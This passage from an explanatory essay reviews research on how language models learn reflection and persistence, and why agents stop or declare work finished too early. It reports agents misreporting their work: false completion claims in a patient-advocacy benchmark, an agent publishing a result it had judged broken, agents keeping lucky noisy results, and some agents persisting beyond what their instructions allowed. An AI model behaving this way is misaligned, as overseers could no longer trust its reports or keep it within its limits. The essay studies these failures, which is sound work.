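| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

The three models distilled from versions of R1 corrected about half as large a share of their mistakes as the reward-trained models did. One possible explanation is that imitation passes on the habit of rechecking more fully than the ability to find the error. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because Qwen3-8B, which also learned by distillation, did best of all, and the models differ in size and in which problems they got wrong.

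Reflection after the first answer does add some accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9 percent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. Adding a second small model, which predicted from the question whether further reflection would help, reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still cut token use by 24.5 percent.

### Cutting traces after the first to the sixth answer

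Kang and colleagues then varied the amount of reflection in the demonstrations. They took mathematics problems that R1 or Qwen3-8B had solved and kept only traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace after one of its first six stated answers, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and let the original model write the final reply. Every example was therefore complete, unlike the broken-off examples in the s1 experiment.

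This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Examples cut at the sixth answer averaged roughly 8,200 tokens, about twice as long as those cut at the first, so the sixth-answer set contained 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 in the first-answer set. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the longest version were 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained on the shortest, despite having seen half as many problems. They wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but about the same number of tokens before the first answer. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of the 4.05 points, and changes made during reflection for only 0.3. With traces from R1, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15.

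The longer demonstrations helped the models solve problems but also taught them to write thousands of extra tokens that rarely improved the result. Kang and colleagues suggest that later parts of a trace often show a second way to solve the problem, and that this variety improves a model's first attempt on new problems. They did not test this directly.

Their method probably undercounts revision, because it counts only what happens after the first complete answer. If that answer is correct, it is treated as a correct first try, even if the model fixed several mistakes before stating it. In Countdown, for instance, most of the useful backtracking comes before the solver has found a solution.

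### Sounding doubtful and finding mistakes

A model can learn to imitate the form of revision, with second thoughts, rechecked sums and the word "wait", without learning when revision is needed. Nearly all the models that Kou and colleagues studied began using "wait" after their developers fine-tuned them on traces. Learning when to revise depends on telling right answers from wrong ones, as in the earlier retry example.

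Ye and colleagues print an example of LIMO's self-reflection in which the model rechecks a value that was already correct. It writes, "Wait, 24 minutes is 0.4 hours? Wait, no," then divides 24 by 60 and gets 0.4 hours again. The passage has the form of self-reflection but little substance, although checking the conversion did no harm.

An example from s1 shows the opposite failure. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", the model goes through the letters, counts two and tries to stop. Software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". The model then rereads the question, counts three and writes that its first answer came from reading too quickly. It was able to correct the mistake, but without the added "Wait" it would have stopped before doing so.

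Muennighoff and colleagues call this technique budget forcing. Using it twice raised s1's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0 to 53.3 percent, and using it four times raised the score to 56.7 percent, a total gain of two problems. Further use brought no more improvement. For the version trained on R1's traces, budget forcing made no difference on AIME 2024 or 2025. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models arises because cutting their reasoning short makes them worse. Models like R1, by contrast, learned during reinforcement learning to do better than before by reasoning more.

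If the form is easy to copy, better examples might also teach the use. Kang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 problems, each with two traces. One trace changed a wrong answer to a right one at least once, and the other only restated right answers. They built five training sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the problems had the corrective trace.

The share of corrective traces made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the probability that the next stated answer was right ranged from 5.0 to 5.9 percent for Llama and from 3.6 to 4.6 percent for Qwen. Llama's figure was 5.0 percent with no corrective traces and 5.3 percent with only corrective traces, while Qwen's was 4.1 percent and 3.6 percent. Accuracy and response length hardly changed either.

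One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B made the mistakes in these traces. A model trained to imitate the traces learns what Qwen3-8B wrote after those mistakes, but it makes different mistakes on new problems. Fine-tuning also trains it to write the wrong answer that comes before each correction. Training by reward avoids both problems in principle, since the model practises on its own attempts.

Reinforcement learning did not do much better in Kang and colleagues' other comparison, which looked at two models before and after that training. Both had already learned from long traces. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. So on competition mathematics, neither more corrective demonstrations nor later reinforcement learning clearly improved the use of reflection after an answer.

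### Can imitation alone teach self-correction?

The best recent evidence that imitation can teach a model to correct itself comes from Zhao and colleagues' 2026 multiplication experiment. Imitating solutions that included corrections worked as well as training with reward on the smaller problems, but not on the larger ones. Some of the gain over direct solutions may have come from writing out more steps. Imitation seems to have taught the model to correct itself on familiar problems but not on harder ones.

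Other work from 2026 is mixed and adds less evidence. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) fine-tunes an image-reading model on examples in which it must notice and revise inconsistent evidence, and credits this step with giving the model a strong starting ability to correct itself. It calls the step a "cold start", a term that normally means preparation for a later stage of training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues the opposite, citing two earlier methods, SCoRe and S²R, as proof that reinforcement learning, not SFT, makes self-correction usable. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that this claim is too strong for problems close to the training examples.

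### Long traces carry an earlier reward

Most of the long demonstrations in these experiments came from models that had usually learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distillation set is the clearest case, since most of its traces came from R1 after a first round of reinforcement learning. The smaller models trained on this set received no reward themselves, but they imitated text that earlier reinforcement learning had shaped, including where the reasoning stopped.

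The same is true of the few thousand examples that R1 started from. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve each problem several times and kept correct, readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, another model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much. People did much to shape how R1 sounds, but the reasoning they edited came from a model trained by reward.

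Many later projects took their demonstrations from R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes training sets that typically pair mathematics or coding problems with checked traces from R1. These projects' results therefore aren't independent evidence of what imitation can do without reward.

However, the traces do not all need to have earned a reward. A grader judged only 53.6 percent of s1's traces correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues found that wrong solutions with real backtracking prepared Llama for reinforcement learning as well as correct ones did. A model seems to learn a way of working from another model's traces, and a trace can show this even when its final answer is wrong.

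None of this tests longer human work. The s1 collection included 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams with handwritten solutions involving difficult proofs, but Muennighoff and colleagues trained on the Google model's reasoning. LIMO's pool of solutions included some by human experts, but Ye and colleagues sorted the pool by quality regardless of who wrote each solution, so their results can't isolate the effect of the human solutions.

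Even the longest of these demonstrations would do little to teach a model to ask questions more often. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation, so almost none could show a model asking a question and using the reply. To test fairly whether the time spent matters, researchers would have people spend minutes on some problems and hours on others, writing down their doubts and wrong turns in both cases, and then train one model on each set.

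## How did agents come to work for hours?

A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens about a mathematics problem is still writing a single reply. An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so it can work for hours. Such long runs look like strong evidence against the idea that models answer in one shot because the human data they learned from is short. An agent that had learned from that data to stop after a few minutes' worth of work should not work through the night.

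When people say that an agent "works for hours," they may mean one of three things. The first is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The second is its run length, which is how long the agent itself works. The third is unbroken work, which is the longest stretch that one copy of the model works without a restart.

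Jarred Sumner's account of porting Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, shows that the total agent work in a project can far exceed the length of any single run. The port took 11 days, with about 50 workflows running in parallel. If all 50 ran throughout, they add up to 550 days of agent work, but each workflow could have lasted less than a day. The project doesn't establish a time horizon either, since one success is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

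The evaluation organisation METR makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could share the work. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

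### What a time horizon measures

To estimate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If b were 1, the 80 percent horizon would be a quarter as long.

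When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model also solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR without a good upper bound on its horizon. In May 2026 METR added a notice that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

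In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and don't extend to work that depends on judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

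The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and software can check whether the agent succeeded. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research work than the METR chart suggests.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be weak evidence about when a model stops working. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less information and often write code in one attempt where a person would go back and forth. A model could therefore double its time horizon by getting more things right on the first attempt, with no change in how readily it stops, checks or revises.

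A long run may achieve very little. In 2026 METR gave agents a problem from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents had continuous access to powerful hardware, and experiments accounted for around 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had kept the luckiest results from noisy measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimated that a human would become the better investment once the budget reached about $3,000, if not sooner.

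### What the harness contributes

The harness, the software around the model, can make a run last much longer than the model would work on its own. Without help, a run has to end when the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, is full. An agent that reads files and program output fills this window quickly. Many harnesses get around this limit by having the model summarise its work so far, then starting a fresh context with the summary and the original task.

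Summaries lose detail, so agents also keep notes on disk, such as a plan, a record of failed attempts and a list of remaining tasks. A new copy of the model can read the notes and continue the work. The list also affects when the model stops, because a model that has just read five unfinished tasks is less likely to write a conclusion.

A restart loop keeps an agent working after the model decides to stop. Each time the model ends its turn, a script starts it again with the same instructions, perhaps until a set of tests passes. If the model stops after 20 minutes on average, 36 sessions in a row make a 12-hour run. Muennighoff and colleagues did the same thing on a small scale by having software block the end of a reasoning trace and add "Wait". Parallel agents extend the work by dividing a project into pieces that each need only a short run.

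Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests that much of the recent improvement in agents comes from additions like these and other conventional software more than from larger models, but he doesn't measure their share. METR's figures can't separate the two contributions, because it always tests a model together with a harness chosen to suit it.

A 12-hour run is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to persist. Better evidence would come from cases where the model was free to stop. Researchers could keep the harness and instructions fixed, change only the training, and measure how often the agent stops with time left. Two published training experiments with opposite approaches come fairly close to this.

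### Learning not to give up in AppWorld

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained an agent by reward alone in AppWorld. AppWorld simulates nine consumer apps for things like email, payments and music. A typical request is to pay two friends what the user owes them for a trip, which requires finding the amounts in the user's text messages. The agent writes short pieces of Python code, sees what each one returns, and continues until it declares the task complete. It can call 457 functions, so it has to look some of them up to make much progress.

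They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through SFT, and used only 72 training tasks from 24 scenarios. The agent made six attempts at each task. Its reward was the share of the task's automatic tests that it passed, including tests for unwanted side effects. Their algorithm, LOOP, is a version of PPO that compares each attempt with the average of the other five:

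Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other five rewards)/5.

Suppose five attempts give up halfway and pass half the tests, while the sixth carries on and passes them all. The sixth has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and each of the others has 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Training then makes carrying on more likely. As with GRPO, the model would learn nothing from six equal scores.

The table gives the share of tasks completed in two test sets. The harder set includes apps that were not in the agent's training.

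| Training in AppWorld | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating the benchmark's own solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Imitating the model's successful attempts, one round | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| The same, over many rounds | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

OpenAI's o1, a much larger model with no training in AppWorld, completed 61.9 percent of the normal tasks and 36.7 percent of the harder ones.

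The second row is the most interesting for the short-data explanation, because training on correct solutions made the agent far worse than no training at all. Chen and colleagues had made these solutions by converting finished programs into the agent's format, so the right function calls were already in them. The agent probably got worse because it learned to write such calls without first finding out what they were. Training on the model's own successes, which included its searches, worked much better. This fits the earlier evidence that even carefully made demonstrations do harm when they leave out the process.

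Chen and colleagues also compared the agent's behaviour before and after training with LOOP. Before training, the agent often responded to a failed call by declaring the app unavailable and moving on to another part of the task. Afterwards it tended to find the mistake and try again, and the rate of giving up on a failed call fell from 0.23 to 0.076. Execution errors per turn fell by nearly the same factor, from 0.23 to 0.082, so the agent may have given up less often partly because it had fewer failures.

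Other changes suggest more careful work. The agent looked up documentation 4.7 times per run, up from 3.0. It used "assuming" and related words about 30 times less often. In one task, it searched the phone's contacts for the user's roommates, whereas before it had assumed they were the user's friends on the payment app. It also stopped sending several blocks of code at once before seeing whether the first one worked. But overall it wrote slightly less code per run, 2,835 characters compared with 3,132.

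The model learned this persistence from the reward, after earlier training had left it inclined to give up. It needed no demonstrations of perseverance, though it must already have recovered from errors occasionally before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues capped runs at 40 interactions in training and 50 in testing, so the experiment shows an agent learning to get past obstacles but did not test whether it could work all day.

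### Learning to use twelve hours

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an agent for very long runs. It has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by reading it, writing the code and running experiments, which can take around 12 hours. They tested it on PaperBench, which has 20 such papers and uses another model to grade the code against a detailed list of requirements.

Liu, Ma and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a base model with 106 billion parameters, and first gave it general supervised fine-tuning in knowledge, coding, mathematics and search. To produce long demonstrations, they used an automated pipeline to collect papers from leading conferences and write lists of grading criteria from each paper and its official code. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet then attempted the tasks, and they kept several thousand good attempts.

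These records were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the same opening, which held the task and the part where the agent reads the paper, followed by a later stretch of the work:

piece i = [opening, observation and action at step tᵢ, …, observation and action at step tᵢ + L − 1].

L is the number of steps that fit. The model learned to predict the actions in each piece. Most pieces break off in the middle of the work, like the cut-off traces that made a model reason three times as long in the s1 experiment. Unlike those traces, a KLong piece from the end of a run can still show the model how to finish.

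After general SFT, the agent took 114.9 turns on average and ran for 1.52 hours. After training on the long demonstrations, it took 732.7 turns and ran for 8.88 hours, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 percent. The agent ran longer because it took more turns, as the time per turn hardly changed, from 48 seconds to 44.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a time limit of two hours per attempt, then four, then six. The score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 percent. The final model beat the version trained only on demonstrations on 14 of the 20 papers and did worse on the other six. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose work the model had imitated, scored 69.8 percent.

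The persistence in these runs has several possible sources. Early in a run, the harness prevents the agent from using the tool that ends the task. It also interrupts with a reminder if the agent has not read all the required files. The printed instructions tell the agent to "Keep working until the time limit expires" and to keep improving its first working solution.

But Liu, Ma and colleagues apparently used the same set-up for every version on PaperBench, and the version with only general SFT still stopped after an hour and a half on average. The instructions and harness were therefore not enough to keep it working longer. The long demonstrations accounted for most of the difference in working time, much as the short-data explanation predicts.

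The demonstrations differed from the earlier training in content as well as length, so it is less clear what they changed. General SFT had not covered reproducing papers, and an agent may stop early because it hasn't learned what to do next. A fairer comparison would be between one version trained on complete long runs and another trained on equally good runs of smaller reproduction tasks. The demonstrations also came from another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose own persistence remains unexplained.

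The reward stage probably did little to teach the agent when to stop. Its longest time limit, six hours, was shorter than the 8.88 hours that the agent already ran on average. Most attempts ended together when time ran out, which created a backlog at the grading stage. An attempt cut off by the time limit contains no decision to finish, so the reward could only strengthen better use of the available time. The number of turns did rise during this training, along with the score.

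The reward stage also had only small effects on other kinds of work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the agent solved 304 of 500 problems before reinforcement learning and 314 after. On a hard set of 48 command-line tasks, it solved seven before and eight after.

### Long examples from software histories

Another source of long examples is the history that programmers leave when they build software together, which *daVinci-Agency* uses to construct training data. A repository keeps the order in which people made changes, and often the bug reports and reviews that led to them. Programmers may add a feature one week, find the next week that it broke something else, and need two more repairs before it works. Such a history is much closer to a record of long work than a finished demonstration is, and it may cover months of work.

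A repository's history is an incomplete record of how programmers worked. They save the changes they want to keep, so the history leaves out most dead ends and the time spent reading code before the first edit. To turn a history into a demonstration for an agent, a developer has to fill in the missing steps, for example by having a model do the work and comparing its result with what the programmers did.

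The KLong pipeline similarly draws on human work. It used papers and their official code, which took researchers a great deal of time to produce, to set problems and write the grading lists. An agent's training can therefore draw on hours or months of human effort even when nobody demonstrates the task. Counting only the time annotators spent on each example leaves out this effort.

### What developers disclose

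Papers on experiments like these give the time limits, starting models and sources of demonstrations, but no comparable account of the largest developers' newest agents appears to be public. A time horizon from METR or a story about an 11-day project describes only the finished agent. It can't be used to work out how long the training tasks were, how many successful runs served as demonstrations, or whether people or models produced the first demonstrations.

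The missing information matters because very different methods could produce the same long run. An agent might persist because it imitated an earlier agent, because its reward kept rising with further work, or because a script restarted it every time it stopped. Some agents in 2026 persisted beyond what their instructions allowed, which we would not expect from training on short demonstrations. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer trained an agent on a particular task. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on the NanoGPT speedrun, so an agent that keeps finding improvements there may be persistent in general or may have practiced that task.

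## Why do agents still declare work finished too early?

Agents that can work for hours still often stop, or report a task done, before finishing the required work. Reasoning models do this too, even though developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, so that training has not removed the problem. The short-data explanation is that the models first imitated short, finished examples and never lost the habit, but short tasks during reinforcement learning, graders that accept partial work, and poor knowledge of what work remains could each have the same effect.

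### Stopping early when nothing forces a stop

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an empty workspace and a description, about 18,800 tokens long on average, of a Python library. The agent had to write the entire library without help, with no limit on turns. It ended the job by calling a tool named "finish", and the original project's tests then ran on the result. The agent never saw those tests, though the description was meant to cover everything they checked.

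Ding and colleagues counted two kinds of ending across 104 libraries. In an early termination, the agent calls finish in fewer than 100 turns. In a non-finish, it never calls finish, either because it stops to wait for the user or because the session times out.

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Average turns | Tests passed | Libraries passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 | 37.0% | 5 |
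| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 | 21.7% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 | 13.8% | 1 |

All three models date from 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the contrast between them matters more than their scores. In about half of its tasks, Qwen3-Thinking declared that it was done after fairly little work. GPT-5 rarely did so but had a different problem. It tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether to proceed.

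The 100-turn threshold is a crude measure because it doesn't account for whether any work remained when the agent called finish. This hardly matters for Qwen3-Thinking. It finished early on about 51 tasks and only one of its libraries passed every test, so nearly all of those early finishes left something broken. But the threshold understates the problem for Claude Sonnet 4, which took longer to call finish. It did so on about 102 tasks and produced only five fully working libraries, so in at least 97 cases it handed over a library with failing tests.

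Ding and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-Thinking concludes from its reasoning alone that its code works and therefore never runs it, which they call a "hallucination of verification". They did not test this idea, but it is consistent with the results for Qwen3-Instruct, a model of the same size and family that doesn't reason at length before acting. Qwen3-Instruct took 213 turns on average and made about 100 tool calls per task, compared with 30 for Qwen3-Thinking, and it passed slightly more tests.

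### Unfinished cases in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a newer benchmark, directly examines what agents had left unfinished when they stopped. It simulates 47 real cases from patient advocacy. A patient advocate arranges care that a clinician has recommended, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and having the walker delivered. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts and must find out the rest by asking insurers, clinics and suppliers. It can take up to 150 actions and can see how many are left.

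Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted every case three times. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those (71 percent), the agent called finish while required work remained. Another 219 ran out of actions, and the paper doesn't explain how the other 90 ended. Agents had performed at least one operation in 97 percent of the runs they finished early. Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 of its 150 actions, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached that limit.

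Agents often ended a case too early without clearly claiming to have solved it. Reviewers who didn't know the outcome read the agents' closing summaries and found 717 that clearly claimed completion, of which 233 (32 percent) were false. Even if all 233 came from the 744 early finishes, about two thirds of those finishes included no clear claim that everything was done. Many summaries mixed finished and open items. When Claude Opus 5 clearly claimed to be done, it was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

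Two models finished more work when they reasoned more, at least on these cases. When Vasudevan and colleagues turned down the reasoning setting of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the share of runs that reached all required outcomes fell from 38 to 26 percent. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it fell from 53 to 44 percent. Qwen3-Thinking therefore probably stopped early because of something about its training, not because of reasoning in general.

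### Do agents know what is left to do?

The patient-advocacy agents often stopped without finding out what work remained. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, 688 still lacked a required fact, document or status. In the other 146, the agent had gathered all the required information but failed to act on it.

In one example, a woman needs to replace a broken walker, and the brief explicitly tells the agent not to stop at finding equipment or starting a request. The task requires nine outcomes, and the known safe route to them takes 27 operations over five simulated days. The brief never asks for one of the nine, a letter from the repair company confirming that the old walker is beyond repair. None of the 42 runs reached all nine outcomes.

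Vasudevan and colleagues then put a complete, verified route into the prompt for two models. The share of runs that reached all required outcomes rose from 38 to 97 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 53 to 98 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. The weights were the same, so neither model had a fixed habit of quitting after a set number of steps. This is the best evidence here against a simple version of the short-data explanation. It counts less against the looser version, in which imitation teaches a model to stop when its work looks finished, because unticked items on a list make it clear that work remains.

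The route told the agents both what remained to be done and how to do each step, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of information. A fairer test of the agents' knowledge would give them only the list of required outcomes and let them work out the steps themselves.

*NL2Repo-Bench* includes a closer test, in which the agent could see all of the hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed 59.4 percent of them, up from 40.2, and completed 18 libraries instead of three. It still handed over the other 86 libraries with failing tests, although it could presumably have run the tests and seen the failures. Some of those libraries were surely too hard for it, but a visible list of the remaining work is clearly not enough to ensure that an agent finishes.

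### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

Agents sometimes identify what is wrong with their work and stop anyway. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks each, from forming a hypothesis to writing and reviewing a report.

In one task, the agent had to find out whether a small, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. It reported that the small model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain over 60 percent. In its own review, the agent wrote that the comparison was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the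 network or adding a simpler comparison would have taken about one line of code. The agent did neither, and the abstract still opens with the 22.4 percent figure.

In 660 of the 800 runs, an automated judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected. The judge agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues treat this group of labels as less certain than the rest. The runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, so some agents may have had too little left to fix the flaws.

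Fei and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the models, because it appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. Their design can't establish this, because six of the combinations used the same harness and no model ran in more than one harness. All the agents also had to write a self-review near the end, and nothing in the set-up required them to act on it.

The agent had done the work and identified the flaw, but it treated the review as another part of the report to write, so length has little to do with this failure. It may have learned this from published papers, where the listed limitations seldom change the main claim. This is speculation, but if it's right, pretraining text is a more likely source of the failure than paid demonstrations.

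### Short tasks and lenient graders

Premature completion could also come from reinforcement learning itself. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is done. The chance of at least one such mistake in n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 12 percent over 13 steps and 84 percent over 180, about the number of turns the Claude models took per library. An agent trained only on short tasks loses little reward by stopping too early, so training does little to correct the mistake. In reality the mistakes will cluster, for instance just after a test passes, but the arithmetic still shows how a model could do well in training and then quit early on a longer job, without having learned from anyone that work should be brief.

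No experiment here varies only the length of reinforcement learning tasks. But training on short tasks doesn't have to make agents give up. Chen and colleagues trained an agent in AppWorld on tasks of at most 40 interactions, where quitting reduced its reward, and it became more persistent.

A lenient grader can remove that cost. Imagine an agent whose program passes 60 percent of the tests. If it carries on, it has a 30 percent chance of passing them all, a 50 percent chance of getting no further, and a 20 percent chance of running out of time and scoring nothing. When the reward is the share of tests passed, carrying on is worth

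0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6,

exactly what the agent would get by stopping now. If only a complete solution counts, stopping earns nothing and carrying on is worth 0.3. An all-or-nothing grader therefore discourages early stopping much more strongly. Its drawback is that on hard tasks every attempt may fail, and then GRPO has nothing to learn from. Partial credit is a sensible answer to that problem, but it also pays agents for leaving work undone.

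Graders that read the agent's report instead of checking the result would be worse, because they could reward a confident summary whether or not it was true. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how often this happens.

### Short examples that no person wrote

Supervised data remains a plausible cause, and much of the data for agents is short. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to create 5,723 command-line tasks, including the files and tests, from instructions that people had published for real jobs. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then solved the tasks to produce demonstrations for smaller models. These demonstrations average 13.44 steps. If they teach a model to stop after a dozen steps, it learned that from another model's work rather than from paid workers in a hurry.

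Two details of the method could matter more than the length. DeepSeek-V3.2 had step-by-step guidance so that it wouldn't waste time exploring, and Cheng and colleagues removed that guidance from the training examples. A model that imitates them is therefore trained on examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 goes straight to the right commands without finding out what the job requires. These examples resemble the ready-made solutions in AppWorld, which made an agent much worse, but here the effect was good. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.5 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which was 4.5 percentage points more than a rival of the same size that had learned from about 85 times as many examples by the same teacher model.

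Cheng and colleagues also kept the runs that failed their tests. A new model may still learn useful commands from some of these runs. But wherever the teacher wrongly declared success, supervised fine-tuning trains the new model to declare success at the same point. Training on such runs could therefore make a model declare work finished too early, whatever the length of the examples.

### What differences between models can reveal

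Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking appeared within months of each other and worked on the same libraries in the same harness, yet they stopped in very different ways. The harness is unlikely to explain much of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2 and 40.2 percent in three harnesses, though that comparison covers only one model and measures its test scores, not its stopping. Pretraining is also unlikely to explain such a large gap, since a base model has hardly any practice calling a finish tool. Most of the difference probably arose in post-training.

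The two Qwen3 models are the best evidence for this, because they have so much else in common. But post-training includes demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and developers usually change several of them at once. The two versions of Mellum 2 already behaved differently before any reinforcement learning, so a difference in behavior between two finished models doesn't prove that reward caused it.

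Limited memory may also contribute. Ding and colleagues credit the Claude models' lead partly to a context window of up to a million tokens, several times larger than those of most other models they tested. An agent that has lost track of the early requirements could easily declare its work finished before meeting them all.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of one checkpoint on tasks of different lengths, or with stricter and looser graders, and counting how often each copy stops before finishing its task. The AppWorld experiment, which compared several kinds of training from one starting model, comes closest to this.

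### Making the agent prove that it has finished

A simple way for developers to reduce premature completion without retraining the model is to have the harness keep a list of open tasks, as many long-running agents already do. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, models that used the task-tracking tool more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71, and Qwen3-Thinking never used it. This evidence is weak because it covers only nine models, and GPT-5 used the largest share of its calls for tracking but still did poorly.

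A stricter method takes the decision to stop away from the agent. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. The agent can propose to stop, but it has to submit a certificate that lists every required part of the answer and the tool results that support it. Ordinary software then checks that nothing is missing, that each result is genuine and concerns the right subject and dates, and that recalculating the answer from those results gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

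Liu tested the method on small data problems, such as adding up figures or comparing two periods. Each of 22 problems began three times from a state in which the work was complete and three times from a state in which something fixable was missing. Four ways of deciding when to stop then competed:

| Who decides | Stopped too early, of 66 incomplete starts | Refused to stop when done, of 66 complete starts | Finished with support, of all 132 |
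|---|---|---|---|
| Simple critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| The same critic with a chance to recover | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate eliminated premature endings, while the language model that read the whole record made many mistakes, both accepting unfinished work and rejecting finished work. But blocking 40 bad endings added only five finished problems. An agent that isn't allowed to stop still has to work out what to do next, and here it had at most four decisions and three extra tool calls to do so. The method also used about one more turn and 4,650 more tokens per run than the critic that could recover.

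The main limitation is that somebody has to supply a trustworthy list of what the answer must contain. That is easy for a sum but hard for the walker case, where most of the job was finding out what was required. Liu also used artificial problems and a single model set-up. The certificate proves that the recorded evidence supports the answer, but not that the evidence is true.

### When stopping early is the better choice

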